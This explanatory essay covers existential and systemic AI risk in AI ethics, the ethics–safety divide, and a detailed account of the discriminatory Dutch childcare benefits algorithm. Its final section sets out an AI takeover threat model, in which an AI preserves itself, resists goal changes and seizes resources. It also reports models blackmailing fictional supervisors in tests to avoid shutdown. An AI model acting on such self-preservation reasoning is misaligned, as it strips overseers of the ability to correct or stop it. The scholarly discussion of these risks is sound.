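# Existential and systemic risk from AI as a concern in AI ethics, and its relation to discrimination, privacy and other present harms

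## Existential risk, systemic risk and the subject of AI ethics

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or will permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. AI ethics is the research and advocacy that began with harms such as discriminatory hiring software, companies and governments collecting personal data without consent, misinformation, and the exploitation of workers who label training data. These harms already affect identifiable people. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so all writing about one consists of forecasts or arguments.

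Since 2023, when leading AI researchers and company heads publicly warned of extinction from AI, people who work in AI ethics have had to take a position on that risk. Some think it competes with present harms for attention and money. Others regard the two as separate problems, and still others think present harms could add up to a catastrophe. Some incidents fit both descriptions. People disagree partly because writers use the words "existential", "systemic" and "long-term" differently.

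### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they would affect and whether those people could recover. He counted a risk as existential only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that humanity could not recover. A recession is endurable because a country can recover from it. Genocide is terminal for the group it destroys, but it is local and therefore not existential in his sense.

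Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the definition that many later writers start from. An existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". He divided the outcomes into four classes, and people could still be alive in three of them. He defined the classes in relation to technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature and the highest economic productivity that anyone could feasibly reach. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in an irreparably bad form (flawed realisation), or reach it in good shape and then permanently ruin its prospects (subsequent ruination).

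Toby Ord (2020), also an Oxford philosopher, uses plainer categories in *The precipice*: extinction ("a world without humans"), unrecoverable collapse ("a world without civilization") and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation goes on in a terrible form that nobody can change.

The two schemes mostly agree, but one of Bostrom's cases does not fit Ord's list well. Bostrom's category of stagnation includes a plateau where progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level, and never resumes. Billions of people might live decent lives on that plateau, but it would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, since humanity would have missed most of what it could have become. Ord's dystopia has "little or no value", which does not describe such a world well. Whether to call the plateau a catastrophe is a moral question about how much weight to give to futures that nobody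 gets to live.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so it would not necessarily be terrible if our descendants changed so much that biologists no longer counted them as *Homo sapiens*. Greaves (2023) goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writing that from an impartial point of view even our replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided that the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter.

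Civilisation can also end while the species survives. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. If it returned after a thousand years, the same event would have been an enormous disaster but not an existential one. Bostrom allows that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, and says that a plausible story of permanent collapse needs an explanation of why they would not.

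Whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether its effects are permanent, which nobody can observe at the time. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks certain to last. An observer shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe. But the regime might fall in fifty years, and the observer would then have been wrong under a definition that requires an actual loss of most of humanity's future. Greaves therefore also examines definitions based on expected value, under which an event is an existential catastrophe if it greatly lowers the value that one could reasonably expect the future to have. Under both kinds of definition, calling a risk existential involves predicting whether humanity would recover.

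In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods raise a political objection to this way of sorting disasters. They point out that Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide by definition, because genocide destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity in place. The scheme also excludes global mass suffering if humanity can recover from it. Bostrom could answer that classifying acts by scope and permanence doesn't judge how wicked they are. That is true, but he also uses the classification to argue about what people should work on first, on the ground that extinction would mean losing the whole of the future. The objection has some force for AI ethics, which concentrates on harm to particular groups.

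### Catastrophic and systemic risk

Catastrophic risk is less severe than existential risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) use the term for threats that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but still allow eventual recovery. Their historical examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza pandemic. For AI, they suggest mass unemployment that destabilises economies, or cyberattacks that cripple a country's financial system.

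"Systemic" describes where a risk comes from. Grey and Segerie separate systemic risks from misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm on purpose, and from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. A systemic risk arises from how AI affects connected systems such as the economy, the state and the media, and no single actor need have intended it or done anything obviously wrong. This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A manufacturer can recall a faulty product, but there is nothing to recall when the trouble lies in how thousands of working products interact. (EU lawmakers gave "systemic risk" a narrower legal sense in the AI Act, tied to the most capable general-purpose models.)

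"Systemic" describes a risk's cause and "existential" its outcome, so a risk can be either, both or neither. If most banks use similar models to decide when to sell, a small fall in prices could make them all sell at once. The crash would be systemic, because every model worked as designed, but not existential if the economy recovered. If a small group used AI to design a pathogen and killed everyone with it, the catastrophe would be existential but not systemic, because it would result from misuse. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is neither. Both terms apply if AI slowly concentrates economic and political power until one regime becomes impossible to remove. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this gradual kind of existential risk accumulative. She contrasts it with decisive risk, which comes from one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI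 far beyond human ability in nearly every field).

Cases can move between these categories. One employer's biased hiring tool harms the people who apply there. If most employers in a country buy the same tool, the applicants it rejects have few other places to apply, and the harm becomes systemic even though the software is unchanged. Grey and Segerie concede that their own categories overlap, and cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which do not fit cleanly into a single category.

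### AI ethics and AI safety as two communities

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his own contributions are mostly on the safety side, retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and calls it overly pointed but truer than one would wish.

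In his account, the two fields share the aim of making AI turn out well for society and differ mainly in emphasis. People in AI ethics tend to study the effects of existing systems: bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property, and the energy used in training. People in AI safety concentrate on what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control, and above all on existential risk. They also work on accidents and misuse that fall short of existential catastrophe.

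The two fields began differently. Much of AI safety built on arguments about machines that did not yet exist, which Bostrom collected in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Public concern about bias and privacy followed actual failures. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* traces the recognition of both problems to well-publicised cases, including the racial bias that the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 in software that scores offenders, and the transfer of patient data from London's Royal Free Hospital to the AI company DeepMind. Because one group was reasoning about a future danger while the other collected evidence of existing harm, they had different standards for what counts as a serious claim, which probably contributed to their poor relations.

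The dispute predates the public warnings of 2023. Baum (2016) reported that many AI researchers disliked the attention that superintelligence was getting, and quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the dispute was a poor use of everyone's attention and sought to reconcile the two sides through their shared interest in AI.

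### What the ethics codes cover

Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies wrote many codes of AI ethics, which show what their writers thought the subject covered. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's (2019) global review of these guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

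The reviewers found eleven recurring values in the documents. None appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 major guidelines and counted an issue only where the text explicitly discussed it. The two surveys' categories do not match exactly, but the results are close enough to compare.

| Principle or issue | Jobin and colleagues: documents out of 84 | Hagendorff: guidelines out of 22 |
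|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 16 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 18 |
| Responsibility, accountability | 60 | 17 |
| Avoiding harm; safety and security | 60 | 16 |
| Privacy | 47 | 18 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 11 |

The row on harm and safety mostly excludes existential risk. In the documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, harm chiefly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Rarer meanings included loss of skills, damage to infrastructure and effects on long-term social well-being. They do not report extinction as one of the meanings.

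Hagendorff's table of 22 issues has no row for extinction or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He writes that the guidelines leave out AGI and that this is justified because the technology is "purely speculative". He adds that fear of superintelligence is more common among people without technical experience, while real experts generally find the idea rather absurd. His claim about experts has become hard to defend. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he wants people to confront those urgently too.

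The claim that the guidelines never discuss AGI is also too strong for Hagendorff's own sample. The sample includes the OpenAI Charter, which is about AGI, and the Obama White House's 2016 report on the future of AI. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies a passage in that report on "long-term concerns of AGI". The sample also includes the Asilomar Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in 2017 after a conference in California. One of the 23 principles is that people should have control over the data they generate. Another is that planning for catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. This widely known code therefore covers both privacy and existential risk, though it lists privacy under "Ethics and Values" and existential risk under "Longer-term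 Issues".

Few later drafters of general codes followed that example. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Its ten principles include privacy, fairness and sustainability, but none mentions extinction or superintelligence. The closest is the principle on human oversight, under which people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

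The codes also omitted many present harms, so one should not read too much into these omissions. Only 2 of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed dealt with the hidden burdens of AI, such as energy use and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. He noticed that the guidelines most often covered issues for which engineers had, or could develop, a technical fix, such as fairness and privacy. Worker exploitation has no such fix, and so far neither does loss of control over a superintelligence. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what companies and governments were willing to write into a code before 2020, but weaker evidence of what researchers in AI ethics cared about. The AI Now Institute, whose four reports are in the sample, went well beyond fairness and privacy to the social and ecological setting of AI systems.

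### The dispute over "near-term" and "long-term"

The Asilomar headings reflect a habit, which spread through the whole debate, of calling bias and privacy "short-term" or "near-term" issues and existential risk "long-term". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* places machine bias and surveillance in the early 21st century, the governance of AI in the period from the 2040s, and the technological singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) in the 2100s and after. Governments have already begun work on AI governance, however.

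Häggström wants to abandon the terms. He writes that as late as 2021, estimates of the time until AI could threaten human control ran to decades, and the most thorough analysis of that period, published in 2020, gave a median of about thirty years. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, especially in and around Silicon Valley. These are forecasts, and people who build AI may not be neutral forecasters. But calling an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade is confusing, whether or not those experts are right.

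The other label is also misleading, because discrimination isn't necessarily short-lived. The Cambridge authors think that algorithmic bias, rising unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists today. They also think that people who work on immediate problems tend to react after the damage, and that this will become harder as AI enters more important parts of society. In their view, research on human-level AI is too abstract to give much guidance for decisions now. They recommend looking 5 to 15 years ahead, because current trends still offer some evidence about that period and institutions can still change course.

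Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could affect how later ones turn out, which gives people worried about the far future a reason to care about those policies and collaborations. Researchers on present issues could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. The paper encourages the two groups to cooperate but still classifies their concerns as near-term or long-term.

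Prunkl and Whittlestone took the labels apart. They noticed that writers often define the two halves of the pair by different standards. One policy guide, for example, defined near-term issues as those that society is "grappling with today", which is about time, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly with much more advanced AI, which is about technology. An issue that today's AI causes and that lasts for a century fits neither definition well. In place of the single contrast they proposed four questions, each with answers along a spectrum:

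- Capabilities: does the concern involve current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects come soon, or far into the future?
- Certainty: how well do we understand the problem, and how much is speculation?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about harms of every size, or give priority to the very largest?

The old labels "near-term" and "long-term" get the timing of some harms wrong. Current hiring software that entrenches inequality for generations would count as near-term because it is about bias, although its effects extend into the distant future. Loss of control over an advanced AI that a company builds in five years' time would count as long-term because it is about extinction, although its effects would begin soon.

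Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity mainly as motives for choosing what to work on. For certainty, they cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked how anyone could work on that problem productively when nobody has set foot there. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety, emphasized extremity, saying that other things being equal it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. The two motives conflict because the largest possible harms are usually also the most speculative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict is a central cause of the divide.

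They also give an example of a debate in which the labels distracted from the real disagreement. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on it being imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

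Some disagreements will remain whatever vocabulary people use. People who believe that we owe most to the worst off will probably work on AI and social justice, whatever they think about superintelligence, while people who expect sudden and rapid progress will feel that preparation must begin now. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, accept this and borrow an idea from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. For example, someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears loss of control could both vote for independent inspection of AI companies.

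AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on present harms, now holds a position that does not fit easily under the old labels. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) affirms that long-term risks are serious and keeps the organisation's work focused on the present and the near future. It argues that superintelligence and AGI get outsized attention while highly capable models that already exist urgently need governing.

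## Discrimination and privacy: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The Dutch call this the *toeslagenaffaire*, the benefits affair. The authority used an algorithm to score applications by risk, and for years the algorithm gave higher scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. It was a points system with a few dozen entries, crude compared with current AI, so the harm did not depend on advanced technology.

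Most of the evidence about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes what happened to the families and argues that the model amounted to racial profiling.

### The benefit and the campaign against fraud

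Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Families with high incomes get back about a third of the cost, and poor families up to 96%. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance, before it can check the facts. It later works out the final amount and reclaims any excess, so an honest family can end up owing money.

From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political decisions. A criminal group then gave politicians a vivid example by bringing people from Bulgaria, registering them at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with a little cash. The tax authority also had to show that its new detection methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their costs. Amnesty International points out that this rewarded officials for reclaiming as much as possible,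 whether or not the accusations were correct.

### How the model chose applications

The benefits office introduced its "risk classification model" in 2013. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, it worked as follows:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and regularly added new ones.
2. The training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, each worth a certain number of points. One was the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
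3. Each month the model compared all applications with the scorecard and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. Only an application that scored on several indicators could reach a high total.
4. Officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. (The benefits office described the rule slightly differently: in principle it checked everything above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that.)
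5. The official who did the check could not see which indicators had produced the score.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants who were not Dutch received a higher score, whatever their nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. The regulator could document the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, because nobody had kept records of the earlier training, but the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. Staff removed it after retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors.

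The director of the benefits office defended the indicator by saying that applications from non-citizens were more likely to be wrong. The regulator objected that it was a poor test of whether an applicant was legally eligible. A French citizen who has registered with a Dutch municipality can receive the benefit, and so can an Indian citizen with a valid residence permit. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted eligibility better and relied less on nationality, but the office never used one.

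Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. Tax inspectors had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people and traced them to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, the benefits office pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants for childcare benefit in January 2014. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, the office did the same with 363 Bulgarian applicants, after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again.

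### What happened to a family

Once the model selected an application, the benefits office held back the payment and usually asked for documents. Parents who wanted to know what was wrong or missing often got no answer. An official could then label them fraudsters, however small the mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the tax authority to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits. Amnesty International reports that the demands easily reached tens of thousands of euros, payable at once.

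Officials had a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which took away the right to repay in instalments. They applied it without any investigation to supposed fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 in a year or who owed more than €3,000. Poor families received the highest benefits, so they reached these thresholds soonest and were the most likely to have to repay a large sum at once, although they were the least able to do so. A single parent with two children and a full-time job at the minimum wage could receive over €3,000 a month and so pass the €10,000 threshold within four months.

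Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. Others went through unemployment, illness or divorce. The authorities took children from affected families into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes one couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all such children, but in September 2026 it emerged that the review would not go ahead for now. Without it, it is hard to know how many of the children would have stayed at home if the tax authority had left their parents alone.

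### How much of this the model caused

The model selected which applications an official would review. The law and the officials' decisions then turned a routine check into a financial disaster. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, one that had received too little attention.

The number of applications selected also suggests that the model played a limited role. If officials checked 100 selected applications a month, the model picked out about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018. The government has since recognised more than 43,000 people as victims, so unless officials checked far more than 100 applications a month, most victims must have come under suspicion in some other way. Some were investigated by a fraud team that looked into childcare organisations and the parents who used them. The tax authority said that this team sometimes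 looked up risk scores as extra information on a tip, but did not use the model to choose its cases.

With the same model but a milder law, a non-Dutch parent would have faced an unfair extra check and perhaps a late payment. With the same harsh law but random checks, families would still have gone bankrupt over a missing signature, but non-citizens would have been no more likely than others to be checked. The law mostly explains how severe the harm was, and the model helps explain who suffered it. The two probably also made each other worse, since an official who knows only that a computer selected an application may well assume something is wrong with it.

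### Direct discrimination and stand-in variables

To decide whether unequal treatment was discrimination in the legal sense, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens used a test with four conditions, all of which must hold: the two groups are comparable in the relevant respects, they are treated differently, one group is worse off for it, and there is no reasonable and objective justification. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were comparable, but the model gave them different scores. The disadvantage was a greater chance of a manual check. There was no reasonable and objective justification because a less intrusive indicator was available.

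The discrimination occurred when cases were selected, before any official had opened the file. It did not require anyone to intend it or to end a benefit because of the recipient's nationality. The government correctly told Amnesty International that the regulator had not found officials ending benefits on that basis, but this did not rule out discrimination in the selection.

This was direct discrimination, because the rule used nationality itself. A rule can also discriminate through a proxy, an apparently neutral feature correlated with a protected one. The usual example is the postcode, since people of the same origin often live in the same districts. Another Dutch fraud-detection system, SyRI, operated only in "problem neighbourhoods", which made poor people and immigrants more likely to come under scrutiny. The District Court of The Hague banned SyRI in February 2020.

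An invented example shows how a few points can produce very unequal errors. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and that each group submits 900 correct and 100 incorrect applications. Officials check every application that scores 60 points or more. On all indicators other than nationality the groups are identical:

- Of the correct applications, 5% score at least 60 and another 15% score between 50 and 59.
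- Of the incorrect applications, 40% score at least 60 and another 30% score between 50 and 59.

The model then adds 10 points for not being Dutch.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct applications that officials check | 45 of 900 (5%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Incorrect applications that officials check | 40 of 100 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Share of checks that find an error | 47% | 28% |

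Both groups make the same number of mistakes, but a non-Dutch parent who has done everything right is four times as likely to be checked, and mistakes by Dutch parents go undetected more often. An official who counted only the errors found, 70 among non-Dutch parents and 40 among Dutch parents, would wrongly conclude that non-Dutch parents make more of them. If staff then trained the model on those results, the data would seem to confirm its bias. This cycle can end. In the real case, retraining eventually led staff to drop the indicator.

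Deleting nationality from the scorecard would not be enough to close the gap. Suppose the model instead adds the 10 points for living in a district that is home to 80% of the non-Dutch parents and 20% of the Dutch parents. If applications from the district are otherwise like those from elsewhere, officials would check 17% of the correct non-Dutch applications and 8% of the correct Dutch ones. The gap is smaller but harder to find, because anyone inspecting the scorecard would see only a list of postcodes.

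Amnesty International and the regulator disagree about whether the Dutch model also discriminated by race. The regulator found discrimination by nationality only, because it could not establish that the benefits office had intended or could have foreseen distinctions by race or ethnic origin. Amnesty International argues that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that scoring people on citizenship when looking for suspects is therefore racial profiling. The indicator's design gives some support to the narrower finding, since it treated every Dutch citizen alike, whatever their family's origin. There is stronger evidence of prejudice among officials, some of whom referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Officials singled these families out by hand, since people from the Dutch Caribbean normally hold Dutch nationality and the citizenship indicator would not have picked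 them out.

### Privacy harm

A privacy harm occurs when an organisation collects, keeps or uses personal data without a lawful reason, even if no further harm follows. The regulator found three violations of this kind. The benefits office used nationality in the model when it had a less intrusive alternative. It used nationality to look for organised fraud, with no evidence that this ever helped. It also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities after January 2014, although it did not need them. In May 2018 its system still held the dual nationalities of 1.4 million people.

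The tax office's model never used dual nationality, but officials did look it up in fraud investigations. Press accounts often do not separate the two. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), for instance, reports that the tax office had treated dual nationality as a potential risk.

In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for data processing it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A privacy regulator could punish discrimination because European data protection law requires organisations to process data fairly, and the regulator considers discriminatory processing unfair by definition. The German news site netzpolitik.org's *Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination* describes this as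 probably the first time a government had to pay for data-based discrimination against citizens.

In April 2022 the regulator imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. It found that the list broke privacy law in six ways. DutchNews.nl reports that the list included some of the childcare parents and many people who had nothing to do with that benefit. Blacklisting harms people differently from a single wrong decision, because they can also come under suspicion in their other dealings with the state, and they cannot contest a list they don't know about.

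Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did little to protect the parents. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the article did not apply to the model's selections, because an official reviewed each one. However, the official had no way of knowing why the model had selected an application.

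### From wronged families to a fallen government

In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh. In July 2017, the tax authority assured the data protection regulator that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for extra checks by nationality. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office admitted that this assurance had been incorrect or incomplete.

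The scandal became public in 2018. Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry in July 2020, which published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The junior finance minister confirmed in a letter to parliament that the ministry accepted the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

By then the harm had spread beyond the individual families. Citizens who had followed the rules found that the state would neither believe them nor explain itself, and even the regulator could not rely on what the tax authority told it. The scandal was also systemic in the ordinary sense, because a scoring model, a rigid law, a revenue target and an automatic debt rule did far more damage together than any of them would have done alone. Journalists, the ombudsman, a court, the regulator and parliament were still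 able to act, and they brought down a government, but they acted late, about eight years after the model's introduction. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk concerns whether harms like this could one day accumulate faster than institutions can correct them.

Compensating the victims has taken longer than the period in which the model used its nationality indicator. Rijksoverheid's announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (February 2026) reports that officials had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 people who applied for compensation. They recognised about 43,000 as victims, who receive at least €30,000 each, and about 7,400 parents were contesting their assessments. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*, the average payment was €40,400 and the government had set aside €11.7 billion for the whole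 operation. The two privacy fines totalled less than €6.5 million.

Many parents lost more than the standard payment covers, such as a house or a job. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 had claimed compensation for additional damage by March 2026, and 3,300 of them had received it. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to faster procedures.

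The Dutch government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that this target was at risk. One foundation was settling about 300 claims a month and needed to settle at least 675. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the cabinet sent parliament a bill in October that sets clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities.

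### Later systems

The tax authority kept using algorithms to choose whom to check, and in 2025 this brought it into conflict with the same regulator again. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, discusses an investigation of the algorithms that the authority uses to check tax returns, among other things. According to press reports, the regulator had found more than 50 of them illegal because the authority could not substantiate its selection criteria, which breached the GDPR, and because the selections were discriminatory.

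The tax authority considers that conclusion exaggerated, because the regulator only "questions" in its letter whether the algorithms comply with the law. The privacy and discrimination complaints are again closely connected, since an organisation that cannot explain why it uses a criterion can hardly justify the resulting unequal treatment. This time the regulator raised its doubts without being prompted by a national scandal, but it had not yet made a finding as firm as the one in 2020.

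Denmark's welfare system has drawn similar criticism. Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports on an Amnesty International study of the algorithms and AI that Danish authorities use to detect benefit fraud. Amnesty warned that welfare recipients were at risk of excessive surveillance and discrimination. This is a weaker claim than the Dutch finding that a particular indicator had disadvantaged a particular group.

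Some of these systems would cause harm even if they did not discriminate. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme alongside the European cases. The scheme sent out false debts indiscriminately, but its victims were mostly vulnerable and poor because those are the people who receive welfare. The EU's AI Act now classes systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk, and sets requirements for their data quality and human oversight.

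## The moral argument for putting extinction first

The Dutch benefits affair harmed tens of thousands of families. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, and nobody would live after them. Some philosophers conclude that preventing extinction should come before work on harms like the Dutch affair, even if extinction is unlikely. To defend this, they have to show that AI could plausibly kill everyone, and that reducing the danger would do more good than any other use of the same time and money.

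### How a superintelligence could kill everyone

The usual case for decisive risk starts from two theses that Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like this would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

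According to his second thesis, instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He discusses five of them:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists in the future can do more for its goal then.
- Stable final goals: if someone changes the agent's goals, it will stop working towards the present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement: an agent that reasons better usually makes better decisions.
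- Better technology: an agent with better tools gets more out of the same materials.
- Resources: matter, energy and computing power help with almost any project.

An AI system with a goal has a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programs it with a survival instinct. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee: "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

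The paperclip example combines the two theses. Suppose a company gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. At first it runs a factory well. But it could make more paperclips with more steel and computing power, and people might switch it off or change its goal. People are also made of matter it could use. Once it can overcome any resistance, killing everyone serves its goal, even though it hates no one. Its owners could learn very little about how it would later act from its good behaviour in the factory, because cooperation was then the best way to make paperclips.

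A modest goal might not be safe either. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as counting had no downside and it had no better option.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this possibility into a prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their reasons. They argue that AI ability will not stop at the human level, and that developers cannot inspect a neural network's plans because they "grow" it through training instead of designing it part by part. They also argue that the goals developers specify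 in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

Bostrom's own paper is more cautious. He allows that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals might gain nothing by seizing resources. There is some experimental evidence of the intermediate goals. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that tried to blackmail fictional supervisors in simulations to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed such tests to see what models do under pressure, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that they do not show that today's systems pose an immediate threat of extinction.

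### Objections to the pathway

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true but the conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and notice what else is relevant. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without examining the goal.

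Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To endanger anyone, it would have to think beyond the board. It might realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a machine that could work this out could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People do sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. A machine that cannot think beyond the board has no such insight, but it is also no threat to humanity, as with existing Go programs, which already play better than any human.

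One reply is that a machine can understand a moral idea without acting on it. A superintelligence would presumably know that people consider murder wrong, much as a skilled fraudster knows what honesty is. It would judge any reason to change its final goal by the goals it already had. If its only goal were to win at Go, it would avoid becoming kinder, because it could predict that a kinder version of itself would win less often. When people give up a goal, it is often because the goal conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine with a single final goal would have no such conflict.

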